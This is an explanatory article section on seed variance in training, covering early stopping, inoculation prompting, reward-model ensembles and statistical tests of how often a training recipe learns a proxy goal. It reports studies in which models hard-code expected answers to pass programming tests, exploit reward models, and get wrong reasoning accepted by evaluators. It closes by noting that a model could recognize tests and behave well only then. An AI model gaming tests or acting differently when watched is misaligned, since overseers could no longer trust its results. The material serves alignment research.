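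Stopping fine-tuning early is easy, but the last safe checkpoint depends on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 of 40 on one seed and at step 12 on the other, so a developer who applied the first run's stopping point to the second would have stopped too late. "Safe" means only that a test on 240 prompts found no significant difference, and the test could have missed a small effect. A model stopped at that checkpoint still writes insecure code.

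Early stopping worked much less well with medical data. All 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, and none learned 90% of the task before that happened. On average, they had learned 39%. The alignment test's questions are about harm and safety, so reckless advice is much closer to them than insecure code is. Similarly, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment rose as training loss fell on risky financial advice. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a run that fitted the data as well and generalized much better.

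This advice seems to conflict with the XOR analysis, in which stopping early may end training before the intended feature has caught up, but the two cases involve different data. Longer training helps the intended goal when separating examples keep penalizing the proxy, but a dataset made entirely of insecure code has no examples that penalize behaving badly elsewhere.

### Inoculation prompting

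A designer can't always throw out the bad examples, because they may also teach something useful. Inoculation prompting keeps them but adds a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." Two October 2025 papers introduced it, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan and colleagues and the other by Wichers and colleagues. The model can fit the examples by becoming reckless, but the prompt lets it fit them by following instructions, which it already tends to do. At deployment the prompt is absent, and the model shows the bad behaviour much less.

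Like midtraining, this relies on what the model learned earlier. If the prompt accompanies every example, "give dangerous advice when asked" and "always give dangerous advice" still fit the data equally well. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz et al., 2026) separates these two goals by mixing in good answers under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and two kinds of prompt that ask for the opposite of the bad behaviour. When these clean examples make up half the data, the conditional goal fits every example and the unconditional one fits only half, a margin of 50 percentage points.

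*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested this version on three open models with three seeds each. One dataset taught models to pass programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The next table shows how often, on average, the models hard-coded answers on new problems.

| Model | No inoculation | Inoculated, bad behaviour not requested | Inoculated, bad behaviour requested |
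|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% |

The reduction is large, but inoculation didn't help everywhere. It made almost no difference to OLMo on data that taught models to agree with users' wrong answers. On data containing harassment, OLMo's average harassment score rose from 0.09 without inoculation to 0.20 with it. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method, according to Africa and Holmes, who cite its reports as describing inoculation prompting in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

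The last column of the table shows a further weakness: the model still learns the behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. Afterwards, "You are evil" easily brought back the broad misbehaviour, and prompts that merely mentioned code, including "You write secure code," did so to some degree. The model had therefore learned a looser condition than the one in the training prompt, and a user could meet it by accident.

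Africa and Holmes replace the English prompt with a new token that they train to stand for the bad behaviour. They remove the token before deployment so that users can't type it. After Qwen was trained on dangerous sports advice, the English prompt made it misbehave 32% of the time with the ordinary method and 0.1% with theirs. Their method failed on harassment and on agreement with wrong answers. It also hides the behaviour without deleting it. With access to the model's weights, they searched for prompts that would bring the behaviour back, and on Gemma they recovered nearly as much of it as with an English prompt.

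Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that inoculation also requires the designer to identify the bad behaviour before training. Like decorrelation, then, it doesn't cover a proxy the designer has failed to list. They found that prompts work better the more strongly they produce the behaviour in the untrained model, but such prompts can be hard to find. Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, report that their prompts for harmful advice often failed to produce any, perhaps because the models refused.

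Longer training may also weaken the protection. In early experiments on reward hacking and harassing replies, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation became less effective with more training steps. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. Reinforcement learning often runs for a long time, and Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 study in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in that setting.

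## Using several seeds: ensembles and selection among runs

Sometimes a designer can't raise the margin any further. The dataset may be fixed, new separating examples may cost too much to label, or nobody may have listed the strongest proxy. If the seed then determines which goal a model learns, as it did in the colour-versus-shape mazes, the designer can train several models on different seeds and either combine their outputs as a seed ensemble or test them and deploy only the best.

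### Five independent models

Suppose a designer trains five models, and each learns the intended goal with probability p, independently of the others. In a situation that separates the goals, the models that learned the intended goal choose its answer and the rest choose the proxy's. The intended answer wins a vote if at least three of the five learned the intended goal:

P(majority) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

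The chance that at least one of them learned it is much higher:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

| p | Majority | At least one | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.998 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | 0.59 |

Voting raises the win rate of whichever goal already wins more often. In the toy race with equal availability, a separating share of 10% gives the intended goal a win rate of 86%, and a vote among five models raises that to 98%. If the proxy is 1.5 times as available, the same share gives the intended goal a win rate of 19%, and the vote lowers it to 5%. Adding members strengthens this effect. At a win rate of 70%, an ensemble needs 31 members for a 99% chance of an intended majority, but at a win rate of 40%, 31 members reduce that chance to 13%. The designer usually doesn't know the win rate, and five runs are too few to estimate it well.

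With reward models, the designer can more cautiously give each answer the lowest of the five scores. An answer that serves only the proxy then scores highly only if all five reward models learned the proxy. The chance of that is 0.2% at p = 0.7 and 8% at p = 0.4, so using the lowest score can protect against a proxy that would win a vote.

But an answer that serves only the intended goal also needs a high score from all five reward models, which it gets 17% of the time at p = 0.7 and 1% at p = 0.4. When some of the reward models favour the intended goal and others favour the proxy, both answers score poorly, and training gives the policy no incentive to pursue either goal alone. This is acceptable if some third answer satisfies both goals, or if the system can pass the case to a person. Otherwise, a single reward model that favours length can block a correct short answer.

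The lowest score is also noisier than the average. If five scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, the lowest has more than twice the variance of the average.

### When the models share their errors

All of these figures assume that the five outcomes are independent, but models trained on the same data with the same architecture may fail together. Suppose that in 30% of cases something common to all five models decides the outcome for all of them, and in the other 70% they are independent. At p = 0.7, the chance that all five learn the proxy is then:

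0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3⁵ = 0.092

This is about 38 times the 0.002 for independent models. Adding members can't bring it below 0.09, because the shared cause affects every new member too. The chance of an intended majority falls only from 0.84 to 0.80, so shared errors weaken the cautious rule most.

Averaging has the same limit. If each reward model's score is the true quality plus a shared error b and an individual error with variance v, the average of n scores has an expected squared error of b² + v/n. With b = 0.5 and v = 1, this is 1.25 for one model, 0.45 for five and 0.25 for infinitely many. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on a reward close enough to the true one will also do well by the true one, and derives a rate at which averaging reward models from different training runs helps. Whether averaging is enough in practice depends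 on the size of the shared error.

### Reward models with different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provided much of the early evidence on this. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

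On held-out pairs from the original data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when they picked the best of 64 new summaries. Two of the largest models picked the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they didn't.

Each model also overrated its own picks. On average, a model scored the summary it picked 2.21 points above a typical one. Models with the same pretraining seed scored that summary 1.96 points above a typical one, and models with a different pretraining seed scored it 1.68 points above. A designer who checked a reward model only against others fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy would therefore miss about half of the overrating that models with a different pretraining seed detect.

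The researchers then combined reward models in fives. A larger T5 model, trained on the same preference data, judged how often the summary picked from 64 candidates beat one from the original policy. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter reward models:

| Reward | Using the average score | Using the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | – |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 86.8% |
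| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Taking the average usually worked at least as well as taking the lowest score. The exception was the smallest reward models, where the lowest score did slightly better on this task (72.7% against 72.1% with five pretraining seeds). The overall result doesn't contradict the arithmetic, because most of these choices were probably between ordinary summaries of varying quality, where taking the lowest score adds noise without blocking a proxy goal.

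Taking the lowest score also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to a reward model's scores for every answer to one prompt would not change its training loss. The lowest score would then come from whichever model had the lowest offset. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)², which keeps the two scores in each training pair centred near zero.

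Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a reward model than picking from 64 candidates. The researchers trained summarization policies with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and varied its strength. With the weakest penalty, the larger T5 model gave these average scores:

| Size of reward model | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds, averaged | Five pretraining seeds, averaged |
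|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Ensembles helped at every size, but at the largest size it made almost no difference which seed varied. At the smallest size, even the ensemble with different pretraining seeds led to overoptimization. That policy scored −0.34 under a somewhat stronger penalty, so the weaker penalty had made it worse. PaLM-2, which had not seen the preference data, detected more reward hacking as a judge than the larger T5 model had. A judge trained on the same preference data can evidently share the errors it is supposed to detect.

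### Habits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways in which the trained policies had drifted from both the starting model and the preference data. They found five such habits, and the ensembles prevented none of them:

- In the dialogue task, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of text they shared with the original post.
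- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The lists would have been hard to predict from the data. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the dialogue data contained one, so having a list barely predicted the label. A designer who looked for proxies by counting how often each feature matched the label would probably have missed lists.

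The researchers' explanation is that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but much less well far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy into that distant region, where the ensemble members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Using several evaluators failed in a similar way in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems using other models' judgements instead of known answers. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one. Late in training, though, it kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier work that different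 seeds, or even different models, don't guarantee different errors on the outputs that optimization finds.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Averaging scores discards information about how much the ensemble members disagreed. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) used that information directly in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained ten reward models with the same settings on about 50,000 preference pairs and compared their scores on the same benchmark answers. The variance across the ten scores averaged more than 4. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied, so the models' scores differed by more than a constant offset.

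The ten reward models were much less independent than ten separately trained models would be. To save computing time, the researchers first trained one complete model based on Gemma-2B, then froze it and attached nine more output layers beside the original. Each reward model was therefore a set of 2,048 weights on top of the same network, and anything the network failed to represent was missing from all ten. Longer training should also have made the ten more similar, because fitting a linear output layer to fixed inputs has no separate local optima. Some of their disagreement may therefore have arisen because training stopped early, after half a pass through the data.

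Their method makes the policy pay more for changing the probability of an answer when the reward models disagree about that answer. In the idealized version, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

(starting probability) × exp(average score / (β × variance))

where β sets the overall strength of the penalty. An answer with an average score of 4 and a variance of 4 gets the same boost as one with a score of 1 and a variance of 1.

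Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 with the ordinary one, then scored them all with a larger reward model. Of the policies trained with this method, 5% ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. The average scores of the two groups did not differ significantly, so comparing averages alone would have missed this benefit.

The new penalty was also probably several times stronger than the ordinary one, because it weighted each change by the variance. Keeping the policies closer to the starting model could explain part of the lower risk, and the experiment did not test an equally strong ordinary penalty. The theory also assumes that the reward models' errors average out to zero. If all ten overrate lists by the same amount, the variance is small and the formula boosts lists especially strongly.

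Disagreement may be more useful for finding examples that separate the goals. At p = 0.7, five independent reward models include at least one of each kind 83% of the time, so a situation that separates the goals would usually make them disagree. A person could label those cases correctly, and the designer could add them to the training data, which would raise the margin itself. Nobody has to name the proxy in advance, but at least one member must not have learned it.

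### How much disagreement reveals

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error its ensemble can detect. They studied how well language models predict the next piece of text, and divided the avoidable error of an average member into two parts:

(average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − lowest possible loss)

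The average member's avoidable loss has two parts. The first is the improvement from pooling the members' predictions, which the researchers call visible because it is zero when all the members agree. The second includes the errors that all the members share, and disagreement can't reveal it. If the average member has an avoidable loss of 0.10 and pooling reduces that to 0.08, disagreement reveals only a fifth of the loss.

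The visible and invisible parts of the error both shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. In one family of public models, the visible part was proportional to N^(−0.162) and the invisible part to N^(−0.240), where N is the number of parameters. If 20% of the error is visible at one size, these exponents imply that 23% is visible at ten times that size. By this measure, ensembles don't become less useful as models grow, although the visible share rises slowly and its rise depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss.

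Five complete training runs cost five times as much as one. A cheaper option is to train a single model part of the way, then continue from it several times with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this with small character-level models and found that the share of visible disagreement lost was approximately:

0.857 × (fraction of training shared)^0.445

The cost column in this table assumes that each step of training costs the same.

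| Five models | Cost in full training runs | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 5 | 0% |
| Branched after 10% of training | 4.6 | 31% |
| Branched halfway | 3 | 63% |
| Branched after 90% of training | 1.4 | 82% |

Sharing even the first tenth of training among ensemble members reduced their disagreement by nearly a third and saved only 8% of the computing. Training only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, after branching reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Rewarding members for disagreeing increased their disagreement but made each member less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit.

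All of this concerns text prediction, and nobody has shown that two models that predict text differently are likely to learn different goals. The figures are consistent, though, with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models with the same pretraining have too much in common.

Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, with an eighth of the parameters, to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. But loss on ordinary text is weak evidence of which goal the new model learned. On ordinary examples, an ensemble that pursues the intended goal gives the same answers as one that pursues the proxy, so a model that imitates those answers could learn either goal. The designer would need to include separating examples in the imitation data. The ensemble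 could supply the answers to these, but they would be only as reliable as the ensemble itself is on such examples.

### Choosing one run

Selection avoids the stalemate that the lowest score can produce. If a test on separating situations can show which goal a model learned, the designer needs only one good run out of five. The probability of getting at least one is 0.998 at p = 0.7 and 0.92 at p = 0.4. Training one model at a time until one passes takes 1/p runs on average, or 1.4 and 2.5 runs. The deployed system is a single model, so running it takes no extra compute.

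The number of runs needed rises quickly when good runs are rare. In Yang and Park's study of pretraining seeds, only 15 of the 278 small transformers (5.4%) reached an accuracy of 0.30 after fine-tuning on a new task. At that rate, a designer would need about 54 pretraining runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one that reaches this accuracy.

Repeating only the fine-tuning would take far less compute, but it did little here. When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models on ten seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in the results. In a smaller set with 14 fine-tuning seeds each, two poor models scored at most 0.10 on every seed, while two good ones always scored at least 0.31. Only models near the middle varied much with the fine-tuning seed. Reusing only the initial weights or only the data order from a high-scoring run didn't help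 either. When the researchers paired the initial weights from each of ten runs with the data orders from the others, a run's original score didn't predict how well its weights or its data order did in the new pairings.

A designer would like to reject poor runs before fine-tuning them. Low pretraining loss did not identify the good runs, but a simple linear readout did better. The researchers measured how accurately it could extract the new task's answers from each pretrained model's internal activity. Still, the 27 runs with the highest scores included only 7 of the 15 good ones.

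Yang and Park also found a way to reuse a good run. They continued pretraining a poor model while pulling the activity in one of its layers towards that of a good model, and kept doing this during fine-tuning. Two poor models that had scored below 0.10 rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead left them at 0.07. The transfer also worked in Pythia-160M, a small public language model. On questions that required combining two facts, the weakest of its ten seeds rose from 0.22 to 0.40, but reached 0.26 when its activity was pulled towards its own earlier activity instead.

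Transferring internal activity might also transfer a goal, including an unwanted one, but these experiments tested only skills.

### Overfitting to the selection tests

Selection is only as good as the tests behind it. Suppose that every model with the intended goal passes, but so do 10% of the models that learned a proxy. The chance that a model which passes has the intended goal is:

p / (p + 0.1(1 − p))

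If p is the share of runs that are good before testing, a run that passes the tests has a 96% chance of being good when p is 0.7 and an 87% chance when p is 0.4. When p is 0.05, the chance is only 34%, because more poor runs than good ones pass. The designer therefore needs stricter tests when the training data give the intended goal the least support.

The highest score also tends to overstate how good the selected model is. If 20 models would each choose correctly in 80% of separating situations, and each is tested on 100 such situations, each score has a standard error of 4 points. The best of the 20 would be expected to score about 87%, 7 points above its true rate, although it is no better than the others.

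A larger test reduces this noise, but a run can also do well on one set of situations and only average on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. It measured how often a mathematical proof could guarantee that small changes to an image would not change the classifier's answer. On handwritten digits, the scores from two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6%, so seeds that scored well on one set tended to score well on the other. On images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so a designer who chose the best seed on the first test set could easily have found it unremarkable on the second.

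Proxies make the problem worse, because a test can miss one. If the designer selects CoinRun agents with a test that moves the coin and its wall together, an agent that learned "go to the wall" gets a perfect score. Training more agents doesn't help, since it only gives the designer more chances to find one that passes for the wrong reason. A second set of tests should therefore vary things that the first set kept fixed, and the designer should use it only after choosing a run. If the designer picks another run whenever the second set gives a bad result, that set becomes part of the selection too.

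Even a successful selection does not change p. When the developer retrains the system on new data or with a larger network, the new run is another random draw, and the developer has to repeat the search.

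## Testing whether the intended goal wins reliably

Because each retraining is a new random draw, testing one trained model provides little evidence about the next. Choi, Kang and Ahn define a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw, including the pretrained model, the data, the settings and the software. For *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), they surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None of the documentation gave the recipe's failure rate, and only three models had results from more than one run.

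Their procedure for measuring that rate can be adapted to goals:

1. Fix the recipe, including which random choices vary between runs.
2. Collect situations in which the intended goal and each listed proxy call for different behaviour, and keep them out of the training data.
3. Set a bar, such as acting on the intended goal in at least 90% of the situations for every proxy. Choose the failure rate to tolerate, the confidence required and the number of runs, n.
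4. Train n runs on fresh seeds. Keep all of them, and don't use the test scores to choose when to stop.
5. Test every run, count the ones below the bar, and compute an upper bound on the failure rate.
6. Report every run's score along with the mean and the bound.

The designer has to finish step 3 before the first run. Otherwise, they could easily pick a threshold that most of the runs happen to meet.

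The tests should measure what the model does, because asking it about its goals can fail to reveal which one it acts on. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose ships for trade routes, either by following a charter or by maximizing profit. One model read documents about the charter and then trained on examples where both goals led to the same choice. It followed the charter in 90% of the situations where the goals led to different choices. When 2% of the training examples favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, the two models knew the charter equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate.

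### How many runs the designer needs

If a recipe fails on a fraction f of seeds, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a training recipe that fails on a quarter of seeds. Choi and colleagues use the exact binomial bound on the failure rate, which works for any number of runs. They recommend 22 runs for a tolerance of 10% at 90% confidence, or 59 for 5% at 95% confidence. A tolerance of 1% at 99% confidence takes 459. These counts assume that no run fails. One failure in 59 runs raises the 95% confidence bound from 5% to 7.8%, and the designer would need 93 runs if one failed to show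 a rate below 5%.

A good recipe can easily miss the target, since one with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of 59 successes in a row. The designer can plan more runs in advance but shouldn't keep adding them until the bound meets the target, because every extra check gives a bad recipe another chance to pass by luck. Choi and colleagues allow extra checks if the designer divides the permitted error among the checks beforehand.

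### Why more test prompts don't replace more runs

One successful run leaves an upper bound of 95% on the recipe's failure rate, even if the designer tested it on thousands of prompts.

The same limit applies to an average score. Let B be the variance between runs in their true scores, and W the variance between prompts within a run. With n runs and m prompts for each, the variance of the average is:

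B/n + W/(nm)

Testing each run on more prompts reduces the error from sampling prompts, but not the error from variation between training runs. Suppose the intended goal wins on an average of 80% of prompts, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. Testing one run on 3,000 prompts estimates that average with a standard error of about 10 points, while testing 30 runs on 100 prompts each gives a standard error of about 2 points.

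Each run still needs to be tested on enough prompts to show which goal it learned, but a few dozen can be enough when the difference is clear. If runs with the intended goal choose correctly in 95% of situations where the two goals favor different choices, and runs with the proxy do so in 20%, then a 60% cutoff on 50 such situations would misclassify a run less than once in a million. Runs that mix the two goals need longer tests. Measuring rare errors does too, because showing with 95% confidence that a particular model errs on under 1% of similar prompts takes 299 prompts without an error.

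Researchers sometimes substitute repeated sampling for repeated training. In *SHARD* (2026), retraining every model on several seeds was too expensive, so the researchers generated answers five times from each of two trained models, which they acknowledge doesn't replace retraining. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single seed for some bounded measurements over many prompts, but not for a gain from reinforcement learning or a claim that a method is stable across runs. By that standard, a single seed isn't enough to establish a win rate, because a win rate is a claim about stability across runs.

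### Variation between runs as the error bar

To see how often runs fail even when the average score is good, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine language models to detect made-up answers, using four amounts of data, and ran each of the 36 resulting recipes on 59 seeds. They set the passing score at 70% accuracy; guessing would score 50%. With one recipe, most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, several with scores close to guessing. The mean was 88.4%, a score almost no run achieved. Of the 27 recipes with a passing mean, 15 failed on more than one seed in ten.

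Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean was a better check when all 59 runs were available. But 16 recipes passed when only the first five runs were used, compared with 11 on the full set, because a sample of five often contains no failed run and so has a small standard deviation.

Comparisons between training recipes have the same problem. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One reward depended only on making the right decision, and the other added a bonus when the model's reasoning affected its decision. They ran the training with three random seeds for each reward.

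Researchers tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by replacing all of it with neutral filler and measuring the share of decisions that changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when the model kept the first half of its reasoning. A positive difference means the content moved decisions back towards the original ones.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
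| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With the reasoning bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

All six gaps were statistically significant across test items, yet seeds 2 and 3 of the first reward had gaps in opposite directions. The two rewards differ by 0.056 on average, while runs with the first reward differ from each other by up to 0.180. If the researchers had trained one run per reward, the bonus would have looked better in six of the nine possible pairings, worse in two and equal in one. Treating each run as one observation gives the difference a standard error of about 0.054, so these data can't show that the bonus worked. Mendi and Bent conclude that such comparisons should use the training run as the unit of evidence.

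Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar problem while fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy wouldn't improve, so they built several new training sets and spent weeks comparing recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 Greek questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. The usual error bar for a test of this size, ±3.4 points, covers only variation from the choice of questions.

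They also estimated how many runs a reliable comparison would take. To detect a difference Δ at the 5% significance level with 90% power, when runs have standard deviation σ, each recipe needs about:

n = 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

With σ = 4.4 points, detecting the largest single-run effect (6.3 points) would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These figures are uncertain because σ was estimated from only three runs. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the larger effect could require anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per recipe. A difference of 6.9 points between two kinds of recipe did hold up across 15 independently trained models (p = 0.0008).

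Other properties of the same three runs hardly varied. All three reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words. A designer therefore can't use the noise level of an accuracy benchmark to estimate that of a goal test, or the reverse. Neither study measured goals, so we don't know how much goal tests vary in models of this size.

With only a few runs, a range is less misleading than a single figure. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that a change in response style increased stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points on three seeds. The spread between seeds is larger than the smallest effect, so the study reports an increase of 0.57 to 1.24 points. It does not treat three runs as enough for a stable estimate of the variation.

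### Proxies held out of the design

A designer who chose the training data using a list of proxies should expect the model to do well on tests of those same proxies. To learn how well the training recipe works against unlisted proxies, the designer can set some proxies aside before choosing the data and use them only for testing. In CoinRun, for example, the designer could choose the data with "go right" in mind and save "go to the wall" for testing.

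Baines and colleagues ran a comparable test with rules, using a seven-clause charter. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the clauses, and the models learned those fully whether or not they had read documents about the charter. On the other two, the larger model complied 53% of the time if it had read the documents and 19% if it hadn't. A 27-billion-parameter model complied 37% and 26% of the time. Testing only the demonstrated clauses would have missed this low compliance.

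*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) formalizes this idea. The designer expresses an intention as many separate requirements, each with a loss that measures violations, a distribution of situations and a threshold for acceptable loss. Training uses a sample of the requirements, and the question is how many of the rest the trained model violates. The paper calls the requirements "proxies". They aren't the same as proxy goals, but every proxy goal supplies one, namely that the model follow that goal in no more than, say, 5% of the situations where it and the intended goal call for different behavior.

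For a model that is already trained, a proof establishes how much testing is enough. Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence that the model's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 10 points on at most 5% of requirements. The designer draws 120 new requirements, tests the model in 35 situations for each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold for every requirement. A model that does not meet the standard has at most a 5% chance of passing. The arithmetic is the same as for runs. If the designer could measure each loss exactly, 59 requirements would be enough. The test needs 120 because the proof guarantees only that 35 situations will reveal a violation of more than 10 points at least half the time.

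Measuring the gap between training and new requirements takes far more work. Their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 situations to estimate the difference in average squared violation to within 0.1, again at 95% confidence. With a second method, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of situations by about four instead of eight, and they prove that no method can improve on that growth rate in the worst case. But the version of the second method in their proof would need about 4 million situations to estimate the difference to within 0.1, so it saves work only for much more precise estimates.

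These guarantees rest on strong assumptions:

- The designer draws the test requirements independently from a distribution that represents the whole intention. A real list of proxies is not such a sample, because people tend to think of the obvious ones first and may list one idea several times.
- The model is fixed before the draw. A designer who changes the model after seeing the results needs new requirements for the next test.
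- Losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and the designer can generate fresh situations for every requirement.

Ten held-out proxies would be far short of 120. Even with perfect measurement and a random draw, if a model passed all ten, the upper bound on the share of proxies it would still follow would be 26%.

The test certifies one model, so its result doesn't cover models trained with other seeds. Certifying each of 59 runs with its own independent sample of 120 requirements would take 7,080 requirements in total. Reusing the same 120 would require fewer, but a proxy missing from that sample could then go undetected in every run.

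Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method. Each round trains a model, then gives more weight to the requirements it violates before the next round. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it acts. They prove that the system's average loss meets every training requirement if some single model could meet them all with room to spare and each round of training comes close enough to the best possible result. For ten requirements and a net slack of 0.1, the theorem shows that about 17,000 rounds are enough. Individual models may still violate a requirement. The theorem covers only the training requirements, and the paper leaves open when meeting those leads to meeting new ones.

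### When the developer can afford only one large run

Repeating a small fine-tuning run takes little computing time. Choi and colleagues needed under seven minutes for 59 runs of BERT-base, an early language model, and about 2.6 hours for 59 runs of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B. A developer training a much larger model from scratch may be able to do only one run.

One option is to try the recipe on smaller models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using three versions of the training tests and three seeds for each. Scores varied somewhat more between the 7-billion-parameter runs, but the three versions ranked in the same order at both sizes and on all seeds. In that case, the small runs were a good guide to which recipe was better.

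Failure rates are harder to carry over from small models to larger ones. With 500 training examples, Choi and colleagues found no failures in 59 runs of BERT-base and 11 in 59 runs of the larger BERT-large. In the related RoBERTa family, the smaller model failed 46 times and the larger one 13 times. Predictions based only on the small models would have been too optimistic for BERT and too pessimistic for RoBERTa. A method that affects larger models can also have no effect on a small one. Baines and colleagues found that charter documents changed the behaviour of their larger models but not of their 4-billion-parameter model.

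Small runs are therefore most useful for rejecting recipes and choosing between data mixes. A failure rate that changes a lot between model sizes is a reason not to extrapolate. A steady rate is more encouraging, but the bound from 59 small runs still applies only to models of that size.

A developer can also pretrain once and repeat only the fine-tuning. This measures how often fine-tuning from that pretrained network fails, which is useful if the deployed model will be built on the same network. It does not test the effect of the pretraining seed, so the developer has to measure the failure rate again after pretraining a new model. Branching partway through a long reinforcement-learning run saves more computing but tests only the random choices made after the branch.

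Failures also need to be counted again when the training data changes. Choi and colleagues took BERT-base training settings that had never failed on question answering and applied them to dialogue and summaries. On dialogue, 20 of 29 runs fell below the threshold, and on summaries, 5 of 29 did.

A developer with only one large run can still test the resulting model thoroughly, using held-out proxies and situations where the intended goal and its proxies lead to different behavior. The model's training record is a poor substitute for these tests. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents to reach assigned goals and found that evaluation success ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds, despite similar training figures. One agent scored 0.46 in training and 0.53 in evaluation, while another scored lower in training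 (0.39) but higher in evaluation (0.67).

Good test results support deploying the tested model only if it behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. A model that recognizes a test can do what the designers want during the test without having the intended goal. Situations where the intended goal and proxy goals lead to different behavior may be easy to recognize because they are unusual by construction. Training more models with different random seeds doesn't solve this, since every one of them could learn to recognize the same tests.
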